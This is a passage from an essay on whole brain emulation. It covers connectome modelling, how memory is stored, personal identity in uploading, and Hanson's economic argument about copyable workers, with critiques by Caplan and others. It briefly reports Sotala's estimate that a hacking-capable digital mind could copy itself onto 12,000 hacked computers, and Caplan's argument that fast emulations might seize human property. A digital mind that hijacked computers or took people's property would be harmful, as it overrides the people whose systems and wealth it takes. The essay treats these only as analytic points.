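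The worm's wiring diagram is still useful when researchers combine it with recordings. Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Connectome-Constrained Latent Variable Models of Whole-Brain Neural Activity*, fitted a model to recordings from part of the worm's nervous system and used it to predict the activity of neurons they had held back. The predictions were significantly better with the connectome than without it. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* describes a similar attempt to reconcile the wiring with the responses to stimulation. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) combines the wiring of the neurons that control crawling with brain imaging and electrical measurements. Its model switches between forward and backward crawling seemingly at random, as a real worm does. These studies support Koene's list over the simpler hope that a scan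 of a dead brain would be enough, at least until somebody learns to work out what a synapse does from how it looks.

### Memory and learning

An emulation of a particular person has to contain that person's memories. There is good evidence that long-term memories don't depend on continuous electrical activity. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient can wake with old memories intact. A scan that didn't record the brain's electrical state might therefore lose only the most recent memories.

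It is less clear which structures hold memories. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) write in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence is still missing. For *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists: 33 who had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 who had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. About 70% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. Yet a majority thought that reading a memory from a static brain would, at least in some cases, require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules.

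A synapse's strength depends partly on its receptors, and some "silent" synapses lack a crucial kind. Sandberg and Bostrom report that silent synapses look just like active ones under an electron microscope. A memory could therefore consist of synaptic strengths that nobody can read without measuring molecules.

The survey also asked about a brain that an ideal chemical method had preserved. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that it would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, though answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The median was almost the same, 40%, for the chance that such a brain could yield an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memory behaviour, using activity recordings only from other members of the species. With recordings from the same animal, it rose to 62%. The similarity of the first two figures is odd, because recovering a few memories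 should be easier than building a whole emulation. Perhaps respondents thought that structure stores either everything or nothing, or were making rough guesses. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the others responded, so the survey is better evidence that researchers disagree than of how much they disagree.

An emulation also needs plasticity to go on learning, and plasticity is harder to get right than moment-to-moment activity. A modeller simulating one second can treat synapse strength, dendrite shape and gene activity as fixed, but all of them vary over a year, so each needs a rule for how it changes. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the small spines that carry many synapses can change within hours or days, and dendrites grow and retract over months. A scan shows the state of these features at one moment, but not how they would have changed.

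Small errors also add up. Suppose a model's learning rule strengthened a synapse by an extra 0.1% every hour. A one-hour test wouldn't reveal the mistake, but after a year the synapse would be over 6,000 times too strong. Real brains have ways of keeping synapses within bounds, and the emulation would have to copy those as well. Keeping errors below the level of the brain's own noise isn't enough for learning, because errors that always go in the same direction don't cancel out as random ones tend to.

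About 200 chemical species take part in synaptic plasticity. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that many may be redundant ways of carrying out a few basic functions, in which case a few variables per synapse could cover most of what happens. If not, the emulation might have to include gene activity, which would move it from level 4 or 5 to level 7. Either way, researchers would need to watch the model learn over days or years before they could trust it with a person's life.

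### The body and its surroundings

The cognitive scientist Philip Rubin made a broader objection in a commentary printed with Koene's 2012 chapter. He asked how one would emulate a chair. A person sits on it, a mouse might shelter under it and an elephant might crush it, so what a chair is depends on who is using it and for what. Rubin thinks the same is true of a brain, so anyone who takes one apart to copy it needs to know what it is for. In his view, that involves a body, other people and a culture, which enthusiasts for emulation tend to leave out.

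A locksmith can copy a key without knowing which door it opens, so Rubin's argument doesn't show that copying a thing requires knowing its purpose. Rubin is right, though, that a brain works in a loop with its body, and modellers have begun to include the loop. Sandberg and Bostrom describe simulations of a lamprey swimming, a stick insect walking and a cat's hind legs, in which simulated nerves move the muscles and sensors in the muscles send signals back. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, models of *C. elegans* now combine neurons, body and environment closely enough to reproduce basic behaviours, and models of young zebrafish turn to follow moving surroundings as the real fish do. They add that including a body and environment isn't yet standard practice.

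A human emulation would also need the spinal cord, which learns as the brain does. Someone who woke with a generic cord might spend months learning to move again. Including the person's own cord would add very little to the scan, since it has only about 13.5 million neurons. An emulated adult's synapses would already carry the effects of her culture, but she would still need things to do and people to talk to. Sandberg and Bostrom note that cutting people off from sensation or movement impairs their thinking within days.

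Rubin's point applies more strongly to the measurements. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, recorded worms' brain activity while tracking their behaviour, and found that some neurons' activity reflected different behaviours depending on the animal's state. A black box that researchers tested in only one state would give the wrong answers in another. Koene's fourth requirement therefore means recording from a person's brain when she is hungry, frightened, bored or in company, not just when she is lying still in a laboratory.

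## Whether the emulation would be the same person

An emulation of a man called Dave could be conscious, remember Dave's childhood and love Dave's wife, and still be somebody else. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. The two are qualitatively identical, because they have all the same qualities, but not numerically identical, because there are two of them.

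Premise 5, that an emulation of a person's brain is the same person, is a claim about numerical identity. If the replacement argument about consciousness works, it shows that the emulation would feel as Dave feels, but a twin could also feel as Dave feels without being Dave.

### What makes someone the same person over time

A woman of eighty has little in common with the girl she was at eight, yet they are the same person. According to biological theories, this is because the same living organism, or in some versions the same living brain, has existed throughout. According to psychological theories, it is because her earlier memories, beliefs and intentions caused later ones. Other philosophers think identity is a further fact beyond both kinds of continuity, such as having the same soul.

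Thomas Reid raised a problem for the psychological approach in 1785. An old general remembers his exploits as a young officer, and the young officer remembered being a boy, but the general has forgotten his boyhood. If memory alone made people identical, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, but the general would not be the boy. Defenders of the approach usually answer that a chain of overlapping psychological links is enough, even if nothing connects its two ends directly.

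They also disagree about what may cause the links. In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber distinguishes a narrow view, which requires the same brain to keep supporting the person's mental life, from a wide view, which allows any cause. A scan and a computer file would satisfy only the wide view. The philosopher Eric Olson points out that enthusiasts want to move into computers themselves, not merely to create new people there. Believing that they would succeed depends on assuming that psychological continuity is what keeps a person in existence.

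### Two arguments about Dave

Chalmers considers three ways to upload Dave. In destructive uploading, technicians freeze his brain, record it layer by layer and load the results into a computer model. In nondestructive uploading, a scanner collects the same information without harming the brain, though no technology now in prospect could do this. In gradual uploading, tiny devices replace his neurons a few at a time, much as chips do in the replacement argument, though the devices might communicate by radio with a computer outside his head that does the processing.

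The nondestructive case leads to an argument for pessimism:

1. If the scan leaves Dave's brain alive, the upload is not Dave.
2. If the upload is not Dave when his brain survives, it is not Dave when the scan destroys his brain.
3. So in destructive uploading, the upload is not Dave.

After a nondestructive scan there are two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave gets up and goes home. DigiDave remembers buying the same house, but most people would say it belongs to BioDave, because BioDave is Dave. They can't both be strictly identical to Dave, because they would then be identical to each other, and by the evening they have different thoughts and are in different places. The second step, that DigiDave wouldn't be Dave if the scan killed the original either, is plausible because killing the man on the table doesn't seem like something that could turn DigiDave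 into him.

Gradual uploading leads to the opposite conclusion. Chalmers gives the argument in two stages, which together run as follows:

1. If silicon circuits replace 1% of Dave's brain each month, the person at the end of each month is the same person as at the start.
2. So the person with a wholly artificial brain after 100 months is Dave.
3. If Dave survives gradual uploading, he also survives having his whole brain replaced at once.
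4. So Dave survives instant destructive uploading.

Anyone who rejects the first step has to say that replacing some particular 1% of Dave's brain kills him. If that 1% is replaced one neuron at a time, they have to say that replacing a single neuron kills him, though people lose neurons all the time and live. A critic might say instead that Dave dies gradually. But the matter in everyone's brain changes over the years, so the critic would need to explain why that isn't a gradual death too.

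The third step speeds up the process. If Dave can survive a replacement that takes years, it is hard to see why he couldn't survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. Chalmers adds that Dave could stay awake during the slower versions. If his consciousness continues from each moment to the next, it forms a single stream throughout, and Chalmers regards this as extremely strong grounds for saying that the same person is still there.

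The first argument concludes that destructive uploading done all at once does not produce Dave, while the second concludes that Dave survives it. At least one step must be wrong, unless Dave can survive as someone who is not strictly identical with him. Chalmers thinks a pessimist should reject the step from gradual to instant replacement, by arguing that the partly replaced brains in between are needed to carry Dave's identity from the old brain to the new one. He leans towards optimism, but would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading. He is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading.

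The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci is less hopeful. His "counter-analysis" follows Chalmers's chapter in *Intelligence Unbound* (2014, edited by Blackford and Broderick). Pigliucci regards consciousness as a biological process, so he doubts that an upload would be conscious, and he thinks that even a successful upload would be a copy whose original had died. His doubt about consciousness repeats the biological objection. His claim about copying depends on something like the second step of the pessimistic argument, and the most interesting replies to that argument deny either this step or the importance of its conclusion.

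### One person with two successors

On the closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely linked to them, provided the link is close enough. Dave would therefore be BioDave, the biological original, if his brain survives the scan, and DigiDave, the emulation, if it doesn't. *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* (Brown, 2024) defends the theory and concludes that we might survive being uploaded.

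The theory fits most people's reactions to the separate cases, but it makes Dave's survival depend on things that have nothing to do with him. Suppose the scan destroys his brain and DigiDave wakes up. If a technician in another city secretly starts a second, equally good upload at the same moment, neither is the closest continuer, so Dave is dead, even though DigiDave is exactly as he would have been without the second upload.

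Derek Parfit drew a different lesson from cases in which one person seems to become two. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and the patient survives. Suppose they could move each half into a new body, and both of the resulting people remembered the patient's life. The patient can't be identical with both, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Yet if only one half had survived, the patient would have survived with it. It would be strange if the patient died only because the second transplant also succeeded.

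Parfit concluded that people have reason to care about psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called relation R, rather than about identity. One person can have this relation to two later people. Chalmers suggests that we might call the relation "survival". In that sense, Dave survives a nondestructive scan as both BioDave and DigiDave, even if he is strictly identical with neither. A defender of uploading can then accept all the pessimistic argument's claims about identity and deny that they are bad news.

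*The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2015) recommends Michael Cerullo's theory of branching identity, on which a mind can have several descendants with equal claims to continue it. On this theory, BioDave has no better claim than DigiDave to be Dave, and the feeling that he does is a prejudice in favour of the body that stayed where it was. "Same person" then differs from ordinary identity, because BioDave and DigiDave can each be the same person as Dave without being the same person as each other.

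Chalmers finds it uncomfortable that DigiDave, an emulation of Dave, might have the same rights as BioDave, the biological Dave. Someone would still have to decide which of them owns the house, and the problem gets worse if Dave's wife wants to stay married to only one of them.

Branching does not make it harmless to kill the original later. Suppose a clinic scans Dave on Monday and offers to kill the original, BioDave, on Friday. Nothing in BioDave's mind on Friday would lead to any later experience. His death would therefore differ from losing a few days of memories after a concussion, because someone with a concussion wakes up. Under the branching theory, BioDave has much less reason for hope on Friday than Dave had before the scan on Monday.

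### Whether gradual replacement is safer

Many people who would refuse to let a clinic scan and destroy their brains think they could survive having their neurons gradually replaced. Wiley and Koene argue that holding both views is unjustified. To make the comparison fair, they suppose that both methods produce artificial brains that are identical down to the atom. They then link the two with an imaginary third method, in which artificial neurons sit beside all the real ones, copy their behaviour and take over together at the flip of a switch.

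This instant replacement differs from scan-and-copy mainly in distance. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider objected that uploading would require a person to jump from a brain to a computer. Ordinary things move from one place to another through the places in between, but nobody could trace the person's path.

Wiley and Koene reply that minds don't have locations, since brains only instantiate them. They add that gradual replacement also involves jumps, because an artificial neuron can't occupy the same space as the one it replaces. Its centre is about 10 to 100 microns away, and over a whole brain they add these distances up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. That total is weak support for their argument, because each jump is still tiny. If 50,000 people in a stadium each moved half a metre to the left, they would cover 25 kilometres between them without the crowd leaving the stadium.

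Their better point is that if a jump of 100 microns is harmless and a jump of a metre is fatal, survival must either fail suddenly at some distance or fade over a range of distances. Either would be odd if the resulting brains were exactly alike. This doesn't refute Corabi and Schneider, however, because they are also pessimistic about gradual destructive uploading, for the same reasons.

Instant and gradual replacement differ only in speed, and even gradual replacement would be fast. To finish in 100 days, the devices would have to replace 10,000 neurons every second, and to finish in a day, a million. Wiley and Koene again see no rate at which survival could plausibly turn into death. If faster replacement instead preserved less of the person, two identical brains could contain different proportions of the old person and a new one. They think it simpler to suppose that speed makes no difference,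 so people should accept both methods or neither.

Weber's reply begins with the example of a car. It remains the same car if a garage replaces its parts over many years, but not if the mechanics throw everything away and assemble the same model from new parts overnight. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states. On this account, new parts have to become part of the working object before they can help cause its later states.

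Weber illustrates this with an object of 100 parts, in which a new part needs three units of time to become established. After ten units of time, the object looks like this:

| Parts replaced per unit of time | Established parts | New parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 3 |
| 5 | 85 | 15 |
| 10 | 70 | 30 |

If someone replaces all 100 at once, no established parts remain to produce the next state. In Weber's view, gradual uploading therefore involves one brain that slowly turns from cells into silicon, while instant uploading involves two brains, one of which is destroyed. If a person survives only as long as the same brain supports their mental life, they can survive gradual uploading but not instant uploading. At some speeds in between, it will be unclear whether the person survives, but the two procedures can still differ, just as a grain of sand differs from a heap even though some piles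 are borderline cases.

Weber seems right that someone can consistently prefer gradual replacement. It is less clear that people should care about keeping the same brain. A scan also causally connects the old brain to the new one, and a defender of the wide psychological view will say this is enough. The example with 100 parts illustrates Weber's principle but doesn't show that the principle matters for people as it does for cars.

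If Weber is right, gradual uploading would also give people less than Koene hopes. The person would end up with one artificial brain in one place. Sending her over a network or restoring her from a backup would mean reading the contents of that brain and rebuilding them in other hardware, which is scan-and-copy again. She might live longer and think faster, but most of the advantages in premise 3 would go to her copies.

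### What philosophers believe

The 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers included a question about "mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation)", whose main answers were "survival" and "death". About 1,000 people answered it. Some 54% accepted or leaned towards death, 27% towards survival, and 18% gave another answer. Many respondents had volunteered to answer extra questions, but those who were assigned this one at random answered in similar proportions.

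The survey also asked about a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter, and 40% chose death while 35% chose survival. The two questions raise the same problem about copying, so some of the extra pessimism about uploading probably comes from doubts that a digital emulation would be conscious. Only a third of those who answered a separate question on consciousness favoured functionalism. The uploading question doesn't specify whether the replacement is gradual or sudden, so the result doesn't show how many philosophers share Weber's position.

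A person's theory of identity makes a large difference to whether they think someone would survive the teletransporter. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey, supporters of a psychological theory favoured survival over death by 67% to 22%, while supporters of a biological theory favoured death by 70% to 12%.

### Caring about patterns

Koene says that people have a greater stake in their patterns of mind than in their DNA. He is right that people don't care very much about their DNA, since someone with an identical twin has a living copy of her genes and still doesn't want to die. But Chalmers's perfect twin would have his pattern of mind as well as his genes, and Chalmers thinks that the twin's survival would be at most some consolation for his own death. So Koene's comparison doesn't show that people care about a pattern instead.

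Koene gives two reasons for caring about patterns. The first is that people have interests in specific future experiences. If Dave wants to see his daughter graduate, he wants to be there himself, and it is not obvious that a copy seeing it would satisfy him. The second is that each person's way of acquiring and using knowledge supports particular memes, or ideas that spread from mind to mind, which affect what happens later. Unlike the first, this reason doesn't require Dave to survive, because his students or a machine with no experiences could spread his ideas.

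Wiley and Koene support the optimistic view by comparing a mind to a book. Thousands of copies of a novel are all the same novel, which survives if somebody burns one copy. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects of this kind, whereas the leading theories of personal identity treat a mind as a particular thing. The comparison also leaves out why survival matters to people. Dave cares a great deal which of two bodies a surgeon is about to cut open, although readers rarely care which copy of a novel they have.

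Koene also hopes emulation will let people modify their abilities and even their reward functions, the parts of a mind that determine what it finds worth pursuing. Chalmers thinks a person could survive a complete overhaul if each stage were psychologically continuous with the one before. But very little of the original pattern might be left at the end, as with Reid's general. Someone who cares about keeping her pattern of mind might therefore have reason to refuse a change she would survive.

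The forecast that digital minds will prevail doesn't depend on whether an emulation would be the same person, but most people who took the advice to upload would be hoping to survive. How much they risk if premise 5 is false depends on how long they would otherwise live. Someone who will die tomorrow loses little by letting a clinic scan her brain, while a healthy woman of thirty might be giving up fifty years of life.

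Some people might want an emulation of themselves even if they thought they would not survive as that emulation. Moravec was glad to think that machines would inherit human culture, and a scientist might want a successor with her skills to finish her work. These are reasons to create an emulation, but not to give up one's life for it if a harmless scan, or a scan after death, would produce the same successor.

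## What copyable workers would do to wages

Premise 3, that minds on computers have advantages over biological minds, covers several advantages, and a new emulation could not use all of them straight away. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) surveys the advantages a digital mind might have. Speed and copying require only hardware, but most of the others require somebody to understand the mind well enough to change it. The designers of a purpose-built AI might understand it that well, but people who had only copied a brain might not.

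### Speed and extra hardware

A mind on faster hardware could think faster. Even a 10% lead would give it more than an extra month of thinking every year. But computers have gained power lately mostly by doing more things at once, and some work has to happen in sequence. Amdahl's law gives the consequence. If *n* processors can share a fraction *f* of a program's work, the program speeds up by a factor of

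1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

Suppose 95% of a task can be split evenly among 1,000 processors. The speed-up over a single processor is 1 / (0.05 + 0.00095), or about 19.6. More processors could never raise it above 20, because the other 5% would still take just as long. Brain emulation is well suited to being split up, since neurons all work at the same time. But the processors have to exchange signals before each new step, and adding processors doesn't shorten that exchange.

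Sotala suggests that extra hardware might also make a mind cleverer, by letting it follow more trains of thought or weigh more considerations at once. Designers could build an AI to take advantage of this. An emulation copies a brain of fixed size, and to enlarge it, somebody would have to know where to add neurons and what to connect them to. Until somebody knew that, the owner of an emulation could use spare hardware only to run it faster or to run more copies.

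### Copies, rested copies and teams of copies

A copy skips childhood and schooling, which saves two or three decades and the cost of raising a child, put at $216,000 to $252,000 in the United States around 2010. Hardware then becomes the main limit on the number of copies. Sotala estimates that a digital mind as good at hacking as the best malware writers could run 12,000 copies of itself on hacked computers. This assumes that each copy needs only 10^13 FLOP/s, which might be enough for an efficient AI. Koene estimates that emulating a human brain takes 10^18 FLOP/s, in which case the same computers would supply about an eighth of what one emulation needs.

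Copying becomes more useful if employers can also choose which moment of a worker's life to copy. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, points out that people work much better at some times than at others, because they get tired, bored and distracted, and need sleep. An employer could regularly save an emulation's state and find the saved state in which it worked best. For each short task, the employer would start a copy from that state, then delete the copy and reuse the hardware. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

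The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well for one night. The hospital saves a copy of her mind in the morning. Whenever a working copy begins to tire, it finishes its operation and the hospital replaces it with a new copy from that morning's save, so the surgeon on duty never needs to sleep. Each new copy has forgotten everything since that morning. This may not matter much to a surgeon who treats a different patient each time, but a lawyer has to remember her clients. For longer jobs, Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot once a copy has learned what the job requires.

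All this depends on copies that accept deletion. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Someone who cares about Parfit's relation R rather than strict identity might see deletion after an hour's work as no worse than forgetting an evening. Members of a superorganism could also trust one another more than colleagues usually do. An employer could test one saved state thoroughly for loyalty, then run copies of it and delete each one before its values had time to change.

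Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are expensive to maintain. In both nature and business, loyalty tends to be strong in small groups and much weaker in large ones, even where large groups would gain a lot from it. Resetting every copy to the same saved state would also waste what the copies had learned. If one copy becomes good at tax law and another at divorce law, there may be no way to merge them, and a single version that does both may be worse at each. Hanson thinks contracts and property rights would bring most of the gains more cheaply. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy's life would end when it could no longer earn enough to support itself.

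Hanson seems right about large groups, since Shulman's argument doesn't show that loyalty would extend to millions of copies doing different jobs. But the surgeon's hospital needs only one capable surgeon who doesn't mind losing a few hours, not a superorganism.

| Advantage | What limits it | Would a new emulation have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking faster | Steps that have to happen in sequence; the cost of hardware | Yes, if the hardware allows |
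| Thinking better with extra hardware | Knowing where to add it | No |
| Copying | Hardware for each copy | Yes |
| Restoring a rested state | Loss of whatever the copy learned since | Yes |
| Cooperation between copies | Copies grow apart, and some would refuse deletion | Partly |
| Removing boredom, fatigue or bias | Knowing which changes have which effects | Only by trial and error |
| New mental abilities, or skills passed from one mind to another | Knowing how a brain stores and uses a skill | No |

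Trial and error could replace some of the missing understanding. Researchers might try the equivalent of a new drug on thousands of copies, keep the ones that improved and delete the rest. Shulman expects that most such experiments would leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, so the method would be horrific if emulations have experiences. Hanson's argument about wages doesn't depend on these experiments, only on copying and on a computer that costs less to run than a worker costs to hire.

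### From copies to low wages

Hanson first made the argument in 1994 and developed it in his 2016 book, *The Age of Em*, where "em" is short for emulation. It compares what a copy can earn with its running cost, meaning what it costs to keep one digital mind working for an hour, including hardware, energy and upkeep:

1. People go on making copies of a worker as long as another copy would earn more than its running cost.
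2. Copying is quick, so the supply of workers can grow as fast as factories can build hardware.
3. These workers compete for jobs, and wages fall towards the running cost.
4. With far more workers, the economy produces far more.
5. People who live on wages lose, and people who own capital gain.

Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who has become an emulation. She has no particular wish for company, but she might agree to be copied if somebody else paid for it and she expected the copy to find its life worth living. The copy wouldn't need savings, because a lender could pay for its hardware and collect repayments from its fees. Most lawyers might refuse. But if even a few capable ones accepted and nobody stopped them, they would keep making copies until the pay for contract law fell close to the least any of them would accept. There would be more lawyers than ever, a large share of them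 copies of the same woman, but many of the original lawyers would lose their jobs.

Wages would also fall, but more slowly, in trades that no emulation had trained in, since copies could borrow money to learn them. Hanson expected jobs that require a body to be affected later, so janitors would be safe for longer than programmers.

In symbols, let *w*(*N*) be the hourly wage when *N* equally good workers are competing, and *c* the running cost. The wage falls as *N* rises. It pays to make another copy whenever *w*(*N*) is greater than *c*, so copying stops at the number *N*\* for which

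*w*(*N*\*) = *c*

If the least demanding capable worker insists on something beyond her running cost, such as a free evening, the wage settles a little higher. The wage could also stay well above *c* if one family of copies had much better training than anyone else. That family could limit its numbers and charge more, just as a software company can sell a program for far more than another copy costs to produce. Hanson expected some families to do this to recover the cost of their training. The condition therefore fits trades in which many different people could do the work about equally well.

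### Who gains and who loses

Suppose the law firms in a city employ 1,000 contract lawyers at $100 an hour. Together they produce $200,000 worth of contracts an hour, half of which goes to the lawyers and half to the firms' owners. Suppose also that having four times as many lawyers doubles the output, because the firms' other resources stay the same. Under a standard model of production, the wage then halves each time the number of lawyers quadruples, so

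*w*(*N*) = $100 × √(1,000 / *N*)

If an emulated lawyer has a running cost of $10 an hour, copying stops when the wage reaches $10. That happens at 100,000 lawyers:

| Per hour | Before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers at work | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Wage of each lawyer | $100 | $10 |
| Value of the output | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Total wages | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Income of the firms' owners | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
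| Wages of the original 1,000 lawyers, if they stay | $100,000 | $10,000 |

Total wages rise tenfold, but nearly all of that money goes to emulations, who spend it on hardware and electricity. A human lawyer with no other income loses 90% of what she had, and $10 an hour may not be enough to keep a human being alive. A lawyer who also owned a thousandth of the firms would do very well. Her income would rise from $200 an hour to $1,010, and she could stop working altogether. (The example keeps the price of a contract fixed. If contracts became cheaper, clients would receive some of the owners' gain.)

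Hanson argued in 1994 that almost everybody could end up better off. If ordinary people held shares in the firms that lent money to emulations, the income could more than replace their lost wages. He advised his readers to diversify, for instance by finding ways to trade fractions of their future wages for other assets. He also thought governments would do better to tax emulations and pay the losers out of the proceeds than to ban them.

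Hanson says that most wealth consists of people's ability to work, and that is the one asset whose value would collapse. Someone who rents a flat and has no savings owns very little else. To gain, she would have to acquire shares in time or receive part of the proceeds from a government. Hanson acknowledged that politicians have often failed to arrange deals of this kind. The argument gives good reason to expect higher total output, but much less reason to expect most people to share in it.

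### When an emulation would be cheaper than a person

Copyable workers would not affect wages until a copy could earn more than it costs to run. A rough estimate for current hardware is that emulating a human brain at normal speed would take 20,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. If each rents for $2 an hour, the emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run, while a skilled professional costs perhaps $200 an hour. The emulation's running cost would have to fall by a factor of 200, or halve about 7.6 times, before the two were equal.

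How long this takes depends on how quickly computing gets cheaper. According to Sotala, Sandberg and Bostrom expected a million dollars to buy 10^18 FLOP/s by about 2019 and 10^25 by about 2044. That works out at one halving every 13 months, a rate at which emulations would break even in about eight years. Prices have fallen more slowly than that. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that AI chips were gaining about 30% a year in computing per dollar, which means a halving every 2.6 years or so. At that rate, breaking even takes about 20 years:

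| Starting assumption | Gap in cost | Years if prices halve every 13 months | Every 2.6 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested copies do three times as much work | 67-fold | 7 | 16 | 30 |
| Emulation against a $200 professional | 200-fold | 8 | 20 | 38 |
| Emulation against a $50 worker | 800-fold | 10 | 25 | 48 |

Misjudging how many chips an emulation needs matters less than misjudging how fast computing gets cheaper. If an emulation needed 40,000 GPUs instead of 20,000, the price of computing would have to halve only one more time to make up the difference, whereas slower progress in hardware would delay every halving. Computing per dollar may also be the wrong trend to use, because an emulation has to hold the state of every synapse in fast memory, and memory could get cheaper at a different rate.

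Better software would shorten the wait. A tenfold gain in efficiency is equivalent to 3.3 halvings, or almost nine years at the middle rate. Sotala mentions a production planning benchmark on which computers improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. It would be rash to expect similar gains from emulations, because planning software can use any method that gets the right answer, while an emulation has to keep doing what the brain did.

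A few emulations might pay for themselves much sooner. At 2,000 hours a year, a running cost of $40,000 an hour comes to $80 million, and some people earn more than that. But their pay depends partly on how rare they are, so it would fall as the number of copies grew. For the lawyer in the example above, the running cost would have to halve 12 times to reach $10 an hour, which would take about 31 years at the middle rate. Wages would therefore probably fall gradually over decades, unless emulations arrived so late that hardware was already cheap. The wage that emulations would have to undercut might also fall in the meantime, if purpose-built AI were already doing the same work for less.

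### What Hanson's critics dispute

Some reviewers of Hanson's book doubted that wages would fall so far. Hanson reports in *Age of Em Criticism* that Neerav Kingsland, who works on education reform, wondered whether copying oneself might become taboo, as teenage pregnancy is. The economist Peter St Onge thought that running an emulation would eventually be so cheap that no number of workers could push wages down to that level. Hanson answered that for most of history before the industrial era, an extra worker's output was worth very little despite taboos against having children.

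That is a fair reply to Kingsland, because a taboo would have to hold among everyone capable of the work. St Onge's objection is more interesting. If the running cost in the example were ten cents, copying would stop only at a billion lawyers, and building computers for them all would take a long time. In the meantime, people who wanted to run more copies would compete for the available hardware. Shulman expects them to bid up its price until it equalled the falling wage. The wage would still match the price of hardware, but that price might be well above what the hardware cost to build, and its owners would collect the difference.

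Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, made ten objections in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. The most important for the wage argument concerns growth. Hanson had estimated that the economy would double every month. One of his reasons was a 3D printer that could print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. His other reason was that the shifts from foraging to farming and from farming to industry had each multiplied the growth rate by a large factor, and another such jump would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. Caplan thought these arguments were astoundingly weak. He argued that planning rules, scarce materials and any crucial task that emulations did badly could each hold the economy back, and said he would be amazed if emulations even doubled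 the world's annual growth rate.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that people could have said the same before farming or industry, yet the obstacles were eventually overcome. He argued that a city that removed them first might soon dominate the world, so somebody would have a strong reason to try. Caplan answered in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that monthly doubling requires overcoming bottlenecks that arrive faster and faster. He thought one in a million would be a generous estimate of the probability of such growth, even if emulations existed.

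The reasoning behind Amdahl's law supports Caplan on the monthly figure. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, so monthly doubling would be 180 times as fast. If a tenth of what growth depends on kept its present pace, growth could speed up at most tenfold, to a doubling every year and a half. Monthly doubling would require all but about 0.6% of the process to speed up. But doubling every year and a half would still be faster than any growth in history, so the same reasoning doesn't support Caplan's guess that growth would hardly change. Step 4 of Hanson's argument needs only a large rise in output, however fast it happens.

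Caplan also doubted that human owners would keep their gains. Hanson hoped that emulations would leave human property alone because they would rely on the same laws and banks, much as workers today don't rob pensioners. But fast emulations would live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation of them had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance over a year would be around 40%. (This assumes about a hundred generations a year, which gives 1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 0.39.) Hanson replied that he had offered only a reasonable hope and could say little about what would happen after the year or two his scenario covers. Caplan then asked whether the calculation was wrong, which was a fair challenge. One can dispute the 0.5%, but even 0.1% gives nearly 10% a year. The calculation's main weakness is assuming that every generation carries the same risk, since a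 law that has lasted for fifty generations may be harder to overturn than a new one.

If the owners did keep their property, digital minds could win the competition for jobs without gaining control. Caplan remarks that nobody would call subsistence farmers marginalised if they owned 90% of the industrial world's wealth. In Hanson's scenario, emulations would do nearly all the work and vastly outnumber people, but for a while people could own most of the economy and decide what to do with the surplus.

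Caplan's other main objections concern what emulations would be like. He expects employers to copy the most docile workaholics they can find, or to use threats. Hanson had argued that fear doesn't make people good at creative work, but Caplan pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked quickly and well when failure could have meant execution. He added that employers would know exactly how much to demand from a worker if they had already watched a thousand copies of her. In a later exchange that Hanson describes in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Caplan said that at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong if he were right about this. Hanson thinks docility matters much less. Their disagreement hardly affects the argument about wages, because a slave or a devoted volunteer would cost an employer even less than a worker who insisted on time off.

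Alexander accepted most of the economics but found the result much bleaker than Hanson did. He expected employers to edit emulations with the equivalent of stimulants, and perhaps to control their reward centres directly, until they had no thoughts beyond the task in front of them and wanted none. Hanson objected in *Alexander on Age of Em* that such workers wouldn't be the most productive, because breaks improve performance, people whose minds wander notice problems and opportunities, and people who build relationships with colleagues often do better than those who only finish their tasks. He added that Alexander, who combined a demanding medical job with writing long, careful essays, was the sort of person an em economy would want to copy.

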